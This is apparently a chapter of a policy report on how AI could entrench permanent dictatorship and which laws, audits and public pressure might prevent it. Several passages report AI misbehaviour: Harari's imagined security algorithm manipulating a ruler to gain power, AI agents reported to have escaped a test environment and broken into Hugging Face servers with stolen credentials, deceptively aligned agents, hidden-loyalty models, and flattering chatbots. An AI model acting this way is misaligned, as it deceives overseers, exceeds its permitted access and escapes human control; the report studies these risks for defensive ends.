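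Of the things that could end such a regime, foreign enemies are the hardest for one country to eliminate. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work in progress, explains how the first project to build artificial general intelligence might do it. If AI then improved itself very quickly, the project could become an unelected world government by automating almost the whole economy, building an army, disarming other states and stopping them from developing equally powerful AI.

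This is a reply to Caplan's doubt that a country could keep its lead, provided that AI speeds up research enough to turn a lead of months into one of years. Rivals could still threaten war, or withhold parts the leader needs to make chips, until the leader shared the technology. Forethought thinks such threats would be less likely to work against a group of allied governments that controlled the whole chip supply chain. It calls its description of what superintelligence might do speculative. The scenario also depends on AI progress being very fast and concentrated in one place.

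### Reasons it might be fragile

Dictators make bad decisions partly because people are afraid to tell them the truth. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade in 1941, and Caplan observes that in a totalitarian state a warning of disaster can sound like disloyalty. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think "yes men" are one reason long-serving rulers lose touch and provoke protests.

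AI agents have no families to protect, so they could in principle give a ruler honest reports. Today's chatbots, though, often flatter their users, because their training rewards answers that people like. Better training might fix that, but a ruler who had his AI retrained each time it contradicted him would still end up with one that only agreed with him. However good AI becomes, the honesty of its reports would therefore depend on the ruler, and one who really wanted the truth would get more honest reports than Stalin did.

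The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks the AI itself could be the greater danger to a dictator. In his book *Nexus* (2024), he imagines a security algorithm that warns a ruler that the defence minister is planning to kill him, and asks for permission to strike first. If the ruler believes the algorithm, it can get rid of anyone by accusing them. If he doesn't, he may be killed. Harari calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield", in a passage quoted in SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus*. An AI seeking power in a dictatorship might need to manipulate only one suspicious ruler, while in a democracy it would have to get round courts, parliaments and newspapers.

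His historical example is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri and received much of his information through Sejanus, the commander of his guard. Sejanus had become the most powerful man in Rome by 31 CE, when Tiberius had him arrested and executed. According to the historian Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia had warned him in a letter. A ruler who reads only his AI's summaries has no independent source for such a warning. He could keep a few human advisers and several competing AI systems, but they might plot against him, and he acquired the AI to avoid that risk.

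Harari's argument applies to any AI whose makers cannot be sure of its aims, and it becomes more serious as AI becomes more capable. Solving alignment would remove most of the danger he describes. His argument also concerns the ruler's safety, not the public's. If a security algorithm gained control of a dictator, the dictatorship would continue under the algorithm, perhaps for longer, since the algorithm wouldn't die.

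The legal scholar Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that authoritarian states are as exposed as democracies to AI that acts on its own. He points to agents that run on decentralised networks and can control money and computing power without any state's permission. He argues persuasively that courts would struggle with an agent that nobody owns. But a dictator doesn't need a court order to raid a data centre, so authoritarian states are probably less exposed than democracies.

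Citizens without work might also rebel, since they would have time, a grievance and little to lose. But they might not succeed. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, a 2018 article in *The Atlantic* quoted by St. Cloud State University, Harari points out that people who were vital to the economy made the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions. People still have that leverage, but they would lose it as AI took over their work. A rich regime might also pay its citizens enough to keep most of them from rebelling.

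Foreign rivals are a more lasting problem for a dictator, since his neighbours would have advanced AI too. As long as some of them were free and prosperous, his officials could compare their country with those neighbours, and his exiled opponents would have somewhere to live. Better AI wouldn't change this unless one side got far ahead. The comparison would disappear if all the major powers became AI-run dictatorships. Caplan takes this possibility from George Orwell's *1984*, in which three equally miserable superstates help keep one another in power by fighting endless wars.

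### What permanence would require

| What would have to be true | How things stand |
|---|---|
| AI and robots can do the work of soldiers, officials, engineers and chip makers | Not true yet, but agents are improving quickly at some of this work |
| The AI keeps the same aims through every repair, upgrade and replacement | Nobody knows how to guarantee this for even one generation of models |
| No heir, engineer or general can switch it off or retrain it | Speculative, and frightening for the ruler as well |
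| No free country remains strong enough to defeat the regime or show up its failures | Would take a huge lead in AI or the failure of democracy in every major power |
| The founder's aims don't eventually ruin the regime | Unknown, since no government has ever followed fixed aims for so long |

Only the first row rests on a measurable trend. The other rows are arguments about machines that don't exist, and data on past regimes can't test them because those regimes all consisted of people. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by researchers who study lock-in, describes the route from an AI-enabled coup to totalitarian rule as convincing but says there is "little empirical work" on it.

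If each of the five conditions had an independent 50% chance of being met, the chance of all five being met would be about 3%. But the conditions are linked, because an AI good enough to replace a country's engineers could also help to design its own successors and to outpace foreign rivals. Meeting the first condition therefore makes the later ones more likely. The actual probability could be well above 3%, or far below it if alignment turns out to be very hard.

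A regime can do enormous harm without meeting all five conditions. If AI cut the yearly chance of collapse from 2%, the rate for monarchies, to 0.5%, the regime would have about a 61% chance of lasting a century. Loyal machines in the police and the army, a nuclear deterrent like North Korea's, and heirs who saw no reason to switch the AI off might be enough to lower the risk that far.

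## Whether public awareness of the danger could prevent it

The argument about backers assumes that a public that sees the danger can make governments and companies withhold their support. For that to work, five things have to go right:

1. People learn of the danger.
2. They care enough to act.
3. They expect enough other people to act with them.
4. They reach an institution that has to answer them, such as a court or an elected parliament.
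5. They obtain a limit that somebody enforces.

Campaigns often concentrate on the first link in this chain, public awareness, which may not be the weakest. Suppose the first link has a 95% chance of holding, the second and third 50% each, and the last two 60% each, so that the whole chain has about a 9% chance of holding. Making everyone aware would barely change that, while raising the chance of enforcement from 60% to 90% would raise the total to 13%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the links as independent. Real links affect one another, since people care more about a cause once their neighbours have joined it.

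The third link is easy to overlook. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One will riot on his own, a second will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on. All 100 end up rioting. But if the second person waits for two rioters instead of one, the first man riots alone. The two crowds are almost equally angry, so a survey of their anger would not predict which crowd riots.

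People also underestimate how many others agree with them. In a 2024 study, Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries about climate change. While 69% were willing to give 1% of their income to fight it, people guessed on average that only 43% of their compatriots were. Published polls can correct such mistakes.

### Concern about AI and votes

Many Americans worry about AI. In a June 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 50% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Gallup found the same year that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if the rules slowed development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 77% worried that AI could stir up political chaos and 71% that it would put too many people out of work permanently. Political chaos is the closest of these worries to authoritarian rule,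 but the two are different.

Few people vote on these concerns. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list, they mostly named the government, the economy or immigration. About 1% or fewer named technology of any kind.

Suppose 80% of a million voters want strict rules for AI, but only one in a hundred of them would change their vote over the issue. A candidate who opposes the rules loses 8,000 votes. If money from AI companies wins him 10,000 votes elsewhere, he still gains 2,000 votes overall. A smaller group that votes on a single issue can have more influence than a large majority that doesn't.

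### The Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of most Americans. According to The Intercept (2016), 87% of Americans had heard of the revelations. But Pew found that only about 30% of adults had taken at least one step to hide information from the government, often something as small as changing their privacy settings.

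Two years later, the USA Freedom Act of June 2015 ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The phone companies kept the records, and the agency could search them only with a court's approval. Public anger helped the reformers, but they were also lucky with timing. Congress had to act because the law behind the programme was about to expire and a federal appeals court had ruled in May that the law had never authorised bulk collection.

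Another surveillance power that Snowden exposed survived much longer. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect Americans' messages to those foreigners, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search these without a warrant. Congress renewed the power in January 2018 and again in April 2024, when a proposal to require a warrant for such searches failed in the House of Representatives on a 212–212 tie.

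That renewal tightened supervision of FBI searches but also required more kinds of companies to help with collection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Pressure therefore helped limit searches even without a warrant rule. But searches rose by a third between 2024, when there were 5,518, and 2025, and the office that oversees US intelligence called this a slight increase.

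Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, a day after the House rejected an extension by 218 votes to 198. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats opposed an extension after President Trump's recent choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that only seven Democrats voted for the extension, while 19 Republicans voted against it. One of those Republicans, Thomas Massie, demanded a warrant rule. Distrust of one appointment thus led to the expiry, which general awareness of the programme had not brought about in the thirteen years since Snowden.

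Even so, collection continues, because orders issued before the expiry stay in force until they run out (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). A court reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March, and Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date as 17 March 2027. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the power before the newly elected Congress meets. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. Senator Ron Wyden, who has opposed warrantless searches for years, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

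Reformers have had these opportunities because Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date in 2008 and a new one at each renewal. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) suggests that surveillance powers were probably last a mainstream topic in the United States at the time of the Snowden disclosures. Reformers did not need to sustain nationwide anger, because a few senators and campaign groups kept working on the issue and were ready each time the law came up for a vote.

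### When awareness makes people quieter

Learning about surveillance can also discourage people from reading or speaking. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) studied traffic to 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks from a list of terrorism keywords the US government used to monitor the media. Their average monthly traffic fell from about 2.78 million views before Snowden's disclosures to 2.25 million after.

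Penney then used a statistical model to separate a sudden drop from the long-term trend. He left out the article on Hamas, which had attracted huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza, and found an immediate drop of just under 25%. Traffic to these articles had been growing by about 41,000 views a month before the disclosures, but shrank by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15% in June 2013, so part of this drop had nothing to do with fear. Subtracting the overall decline leaves a drop of about 10 percentage points. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have drawn extra readers to articles on terrorism just before the disclosures, which would make the later drop look larger. But overall traffic to Wikipedia started growing again while traffic to the sensitive articles kept falling, which fits Penney's explanation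 better.

Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint. Even moderate fear could weaken the second and third links. Someone who avoids reading about a subject is less likely to organise a protest about it, and neighbours who keep quiet will not learn that they agree. A government that relies on the panopticon bluff might want people to know they are being watched.

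### City bans on facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban police use of facial recognition. Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020, and Portland also restricted the technology's use by private businesses. These campaigns could succeed without most residents caring, because a city council is easy to reach and a few dozen well-informed people at a meeting can have a lot of influence, especially if nobody argues for the other side.

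Police gained stronger arguments for facial recognition when murders rose sharply in many American cities in 2020 and 2021. New Orleans had banned police from using the technology in December 2020, but in July 2022 its council allowed it for investigations of violent crime. Virginia set strict limits on its use by local police in 2021 and loosened them a year later. In both places, fear of crime outweighed fear of surveillance.

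Enforcement was also weak. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco's police had asked other agencies at least five times to run facial recognition searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had spent two years receiving live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras, though the city's rules allowed only searches for particular suspects. The city council had no reliable way to check whether the police were following those rules.

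Local bans also did little to stop the technology's spread elsewhere. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) quotes a 2019 report by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, which found that despite public concern the rollout of facial recognition "has barely slowed down". But police who have to borrow another agency's software five times in several years use it far less than police who own it, so even a ban that police can get around can make a difference.

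### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict the construction of data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry lost 40 of the votes, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and five others banned all data centres. In a poll of Ohioans the month before, 71% supported a temporary ban on new data centres.

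These voters mostly had concerns other than authoritarian rule. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land and noise, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility bills and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had campaigned on the issue for years. In Texas, some people resented a tax break for data centres that could cost the state $3.3 billion. An organiser quoted in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) said rural voters understood that "the same people who are closing our schools" were giving billions to data centres.

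All five links were unusually strong here. People could see the building site and read their electricity bills, so they knew about the problem and had a personal reason to care. Voting was secret and took almost no effort, so a voter lost little if nobody else turned up. Local officials had to take the results seriously because they would need the same voters' support later. Enforcement is fairly easy because nobody can secretly build something that uses as much power as a small city.

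The votes show that ordinary people can withhold compute, one of the resources a system of AI-based control would need. But a company that loses in one town can build in another, and Ohio already has more than 200 working data centres. Companies could also answer the complaints without giving up any power. If they paid for their own electricity, recycled their water and built quieter cooling systems, many opponents would have no reason to object, regardless of what the data centres were used for.

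A movement that formed over a different danger can still be useful. People who first organised over their water supply may later be willing to ask who controls the data centre. They already have mailing lists and sympathetic politicians, which groups worried about rule by AI mostly lack.

### Slow change and secrecy

Gradual delegation has no obvious moment at which to protest, unlike a data centre, which has a construction date. A newspaper could have reported each step at the benefits agency described earlier without giving readers much reason to worry. By the time the danger was easy to explain, the delegation would have been hard to reverse.

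Other dangers would stay hidden inside companies. The public cannot object to a secret loyalty in an AI system unless an engineer or an outside tester finds it and tells somebody. The first link therefore depends heavily on these people, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge whether a company is silencing them.

On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

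The researchers give a different account. In July OpenAI had disclosed that some of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to investigate. Korbak said OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. A joint letter from him and his colleagues said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

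Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Companies need to protect their secrets, and staff who care about safety can still break reasonable rules. But colleagues who don't know which account is true may become more cautious, as the three researchers fear. The earlier example involved a plot that needs 20 engineers. If fear of dismissal cut each engineer's chance of reporting it from 10% to 5%, the chance that it stayed secret would triple to 36%. Legal protection for whistleblowers could reduce that fear.

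### Competition between states

Rivalry with another country can turn public concern into support for systems that people would otherwise oppose. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also quote the AI Now Institute's observation that people often justify the urgency of beating China at AI by assuming that the United States would build better values into it. Americans who fear Chinese surveillance may therefore accept more powerful military AI at home. Chinese citizens who feared the AI race could not use elections to make their government leave it.

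Nuclear testing is a more hopeful comparison. From the late 1950s, scientists in St. Louis collected children's baby teeth and found radioactive strontium from nuclear tests in them. This gave parents an obvious reason to care, and public pressure helped to produce the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed, despite the Cold War arms race, to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

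But the treaty dealt mainly with the radioactive fallout that had turned up in children's teeth. It still allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more of those after 1963 than all its earlier tests combined. A treaty on AI could similarly end the harm that most alarmed people without stopping the race for power.

### AI-made persuasion

AI could also interfere with the third link by giving people a false idea of what others think. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) describes a hypothetical 2029 campaign in a European country. Undisclosed backers pay for an AI system that drafts a popular initiative to deport undocumented migrants and organises the signature collection. The system then fills online forums with posts from invented retired soldiers and worried mothers, who argue for the measure in perfect local dialect. Opponents conclude that almost everyone disagrees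 with them, and the measure passes with 58% of the vote.

This scenario is invented, and the real examples are less dramatic. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* mentions a fake recording of a liberal politician discussing vote-rigging, which circulated days before Slovakia's 2023 election. The paper calls the contest razor-thin and suggests the recording may have affected it. But the politician's party finished about five percentage points behind the winner, so the recording would have had to sway a large number of voters to change the result.

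There is better evidence that AI can persuade people in conversation. In a 2025 study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 British adults. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, which people who avoid politics may not do. A system that already answers someone's questions every day would get their attention more easily.

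### AI as a check on the powerful

The same technology can help citizens learn about politics. Page describes an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to research political questions learned more and became better at telling true claims from false ones. The gains were about as large as those from an ordinary internet search. The result is reassuring about AI's accuracy, but it doesn't suggest that AI will make voters much better informed than search engines already have.

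AI may be more useful for work that people rarely have time to do. In 2016 Brazilian activists started Operação Serenata de Amor, whose software, Rosie, looks through the expense claims of members of parliament and publishes the suspicious ones. Agents could do the same for government contracts or thousands of pages of planning documents. They could also draft an initiative for a village that can't afford a lawyer, which would help with the fourth link.

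These tools depend on access to records. Rosie can read expense claims because Brazil's parliament publishes them, but it couldn't examine a secret agreement between a president and an AI company. Page adds that the agents would have to serve the people who use them, with little central influence from the companies that make them. If the danger comes from one of those companies, its chatbot may be a poor source of information about it. People could ask a rival company's chatbot, if there is one.

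### When fear leads to more control

Public concern can create pressure to limit the powerful, but it can also lead people to ask for a more powerful government. Six weeks after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act with only one senator voting against it. The act greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers.

American surveillance law has alternated between these two reactions. In the 1970s a Senate committee found that the government had spied on Americans because of their political views, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to require court approval. After the 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush's administration secretly started collecting communications outside that law. The programme became public in 2005. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the administration argued that having to seek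 court approval for each target left a gap in intelligence. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which removed that requirement for foreigners abroad. Exposure had led to a law that authorised much of this kind of surveillance and added some rules.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known argument for responding to dangerous technology with more control. Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this may be luck, and nobody can uninvent a technology.

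Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and a large organisation. If anyone could have made one in a kitchen from sand and a microwave oven, cities would probably not have survived the discovery. He also considers technologies that would give states an incentive to strike first, technologies that would let millions of people each do a little damage for their own gain, and experiments whose danger nobody notices until it is too late.

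The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing acts that nearly everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim to have proved it.

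A calculation shows why he considers such extreme measures. If a million people could make a kitchen bomb, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, there would be a 63% chance that somebody did so that year. Even police who stopped 99% of these attacks would only reduce the chance to 1% a year, which adds up to about 63% over a century.

Bostrom discusses slowing dangerous research and changing people's motives, but considers stronger preventive policing and global governance more general solutions. As an example of such policing, he imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings, and human officers check anything suspicious and can send help or police. He acknowledges that a despot could misuse such a system, and presents it as something that might become necessary in a vulnerable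 world, not as a policy to adopt now.

Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism, published 11 years earlier, contains one of the strongest objections. He thought a lasting totalitarian world government far more likely if only one country was left, and global governance strong enough to enforce the freedom tags might bring the world closer to that. If the tags cut the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 2% but added a 10% chance of permanent dictatorship, someone who considered the two outcomes equally bad should refuse them. If the chance of devastation without the tags were 50% instead, the same person should probably accept them. Much of the disagreement is about probabilities like these, which nobody knows.

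The researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the study of human extinction relies too heavily on the values of a small, unrepresentative group, and that the public should have more say in which risks are worth taking. Kemp has also warned of a "stomp reflex", the tendency of leaders to respond to a disaster by seizing emergency powers. A democratic process would make extreme surveillance more legitimate but might not prevent it, since frightened voters could ask for it.

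Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, suggested a way to avoid the choice in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as better vaccines, air filters and secure software, so that a dangerous invention does less damage and nobody has to watch everyone. The idea is attractive for pandemics and cyberattacks, but it would help much less against kitchen nuclear bombs, because no cheap technology protects a city from one.

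The two fears can lead to opposite demands about AI. People who worry that anyone could use a powerful model to build a weapon may want only a few trusted companies to hold it, under government supervision, while those who worry about rulers misusing it want more organisations to have access and be able to check one another. The first worry was behind the US government's order against Fable and Mythos in June 2026. If a terrorist used AI to kill thousands of people, the public might well demand that a handful of officials and executives control the most capable systems. That would create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues consider a route to a coup. The change could come quickly, since Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001.

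## Laws and institutional rules that make it easier or harder

A government strong enough to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands may also be strong enough to stop its citizens from removing it from power. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue more generally that liberty lasts only where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. An "absent Leviathan" is a state too weak to protect people from criminals or run a court. A "despotic Leviathan" can do both, but it oppresses people because society is too weak to restrain it. Free countries are in the corridor between the two.

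Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, think AI that matches skilled people at most mental work could push a country out of the corridor by making the state either too powerful or too weak. The government might use it to watch everyone, or companies and private groups might adopt it faster than the government does and hide their money and activities so well that officials can no longer tax or police them.

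One example is a Tesla recall in 2022. Tesla's driving software had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, which is illegal but usually ignored by police officers. The American road-safety regulator could see that every car running the software did it, and Tesla had to remove the feature. The law was therefore enforced more strictly, although nobody had voted to make it stricter. A government with cheap AI could enforce thousands of other rules just as fully, including many that legislators wrote on the assumption that officials would use some discretion.

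The corridor is only a metaphor, and nobody can measure how close a country is to its edge. Still, it gives a reason to prefer rules that divide control of a capable government to rules that keep the government incapable.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, and a ruler who replaces them with obedient AI no longer faces that obstacle. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should build agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast such an agent with an "AI henchman", which considers the law only because breaking it might get its user into trouble.

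Fear of punishment restrains human officials but not software. O'Keefe and his co-authors imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note so that a disrespectful prisoner doesn't get his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Under American law, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner couldn't sue the agent, because it isn't a legal person, or the medical staff, because the agent deceived them. In a state with strong legal immunity, he couldn't sue the government either.

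O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require tests of AI agents before a government can use them in high-risk roles, such as policing or running prisons. They are much less sure what private companies should have to do. They doubt that banning governments from using agents altogether would be wise, because citizens would lose better services, rival states might not adopt the same ban, and regulators may need AI of their own to supervise companies' systems. AI companies already instruct their agents to obey the law, but the compulsory tests are still a proposal.

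An agent that follows the law protects people only as far as the law does. In a dictatorship where criticising the leader is a crime, it would help arrest critics. Even in a democracy, existing law may permit too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. For example, a policeman who reads one public post about a protest is no great threat, but an agent that reads all such posts and lists who wrote them could be.

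Laws are also open to interpretation. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises three days of discussion among more than forty scholars in Cambridge. Participants asked whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose, and whether perfect obedience would be desirable, since people resent perfect enforcement even of traffic rules they support. They disagreed about whether lawsuits could restrain private companies' agents. Few disputed that lawsuits would restrain a government's AI agents less than they restrain its human officials, so the case for designing agents to obey the law is strongest for those used by governments.

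The technical objection is more worrying. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) accepts most of the legal argument but doubts that developers can keep an agent obeying the law. The agent might be deceptively aligned, obeying only during tests. Even if it does obey the law, a president who controls its training can have its refusals trained away.

### Dividing control over armed AI

Rules about approval make it harder for one person to do that, or to command a robot army. Davidson and colleagues suggest two designs for military AI. In the first, each officer could command only a small group of machines, so a general would still have to persuade many officers. In the second, the machines could act as one large force, but only after several senior people approved the order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. The defence ministry would have to build either design into its command system,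 and parliament would probably have to require this.

Two-person rules tend not to cover the person at the top. Two American officers must turn their keys together to launch a nuclear missile, so neither can start a war alone, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. A rule that applies only to subordinates doesn't restrain the person most likely to attempt a coup from the top.

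It also matters who appoints the officials who must approve the use of force. Suppose three of five officials must agree before armed robots enter the capital. If each independently has a 20% chance of approving an illegal order, the chance that at least three do is about 6%. If the president has replaced them with friends who each have an 80% chance of approving it, the chance is about 94%. Adding two more friends and requiring four of the seven to agree would raise it to 97%, so a larger committee doesn't help if one person chooses all its members.

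No major military is known to require several people to approve each order given to its AI. A 2023 American defence directive requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them, but it has no such rule for individual orders.

Davidson and colleagues also suggest a ban on AI weapons firing at a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising. They present the idea as speculative and worry about unusual situations that its drafters didn't foresee. A drone could also frighten a crowd without firing. Another suggestion is a remote off-switch that works even if the AI's judgment has failed. This would help against machines that are secretly loyal to someone, but whoever held the switch could also turn off the machines defending the government.

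### Several suppliers and audits

A ministry that buys its military AI from several companies is safer from secret loyalties, because a saboteur in one company would control only part of the force. This protection disappears if all the companies used the same AI model to design their products. It may also be too weak if a small part of the force is enough to seize power. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

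Buying from several suppliers protects much less against a head of government, who commands all the machines, whoever made them. It can even help him replace a company that refuses an order, as when the Pentagon, which already had several suppliers, turned from Anthropic to OpenAI.

Auditors look for the secret loyalty itself. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. The teams that could examine the model's training data found the objective, but a team that could only question the model did not. An outside auditor who gets only a chat window is therefore likely to miss a hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see the data, the training code and the record of who changed it.

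They also suggest taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code calculated from all its numbers. If anyone later changes the model, its code will no longer match the original. This would expose a president's technicians if they tampered with the election office's agents overnight, but it can't show that nobody tampered with the model before the fingerprint was taken.

Companies already audit their own models, but outsiders generally need a company's permission to examine a model's internals. Audits also get harder as one company's AI becomes more advanced than its competitors', because its engineers would know more about hiding a loyalty in a model than auditors would know about detecting it. Auditors who used the company's AI to help would be relying on the system they were investigating.

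### Courts, parliaments and whistleblowers

A president with the only superhuman AI legal adviser in the country might find a gap in the constitution that nobody else has noticed. Davidson and colleagues want legislators from all the main parties, auditors, and the developer's own staff to have AI as good as the president's. The opposition could then find the same gap and close it.

Access to the same model isn't enough if the president can run ten thousand copies and the opposition can run only ten. Legislatures also need staff who can use it, but the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it is part of a government department, so it would offer poor protection if the danger came from ministers.

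Whistleblower laws protect people who notice a plot but may be afraid to report it. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, forbids large developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Those risks include AI that could kill more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars' worth of damage by helping to make biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. An engineer who found that a model was secretly loyal to the chief executive would have to argue that this was a catastrophic risk. The law also mainly protects staff whose job is to deal with safety incidents, so it might not cover the engineer.

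Davidson and colleagues propose that agents also alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. This would be useful in an office with no human staff left to report it. But an agent that mistook a novelist's research or a military exercise for a coup plot would cause a lot of trouble, and few ministries would want software that might report them by mistake.

### Expiry dates on emergency powers

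Many leaders who want to suspend normal politics declare an emergency first. An expiry date on emergency powers means the leader has to get them renewed, instead of opponents having to get them revoked.

South Africa's constitution has one of the better limits on emergency powers. A state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. A simple majority is enough for the first extension, but every later one needs 60% of the members, so a government with fewer seats than that needs opposition votes to keep the emergency going.

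In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, so the expiry date restrains presidents very little. They have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that, as Donald Trump did twice in 2019 when Congress voted to end his emergency at the Mexican border.

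An expiry date also fails when the ruler has taken over the body that votes on renewal. The 1933 Enabling Act, which let Adolf Hitler make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then only Nazis and their allies sat in the Reichstag, which renewed the act in 1937 and 1939.

AI could let a government do more lasting damage during a short emergency. In 21 days, a government with enough agents could read every opposition politician's messages and retrain the police's systems, and it would still have the messages and the retrained systems after its emergency powers expired. An expiry rule would therefore also have to make the government delete the data it collected and reverse the changes it made, and somebody would have to check that the data was gone.

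### The European Union's bans

The EU's AI Act has banned some practices that could support authoritarian technocratic rule since February 2025. One is social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour or character over time and then treats them badly in an unrelated part of life, or out of proportion to what they did. For example, a city could not refuse someone a nursery place because an algorithm gave him a low score based on who his friends are. Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

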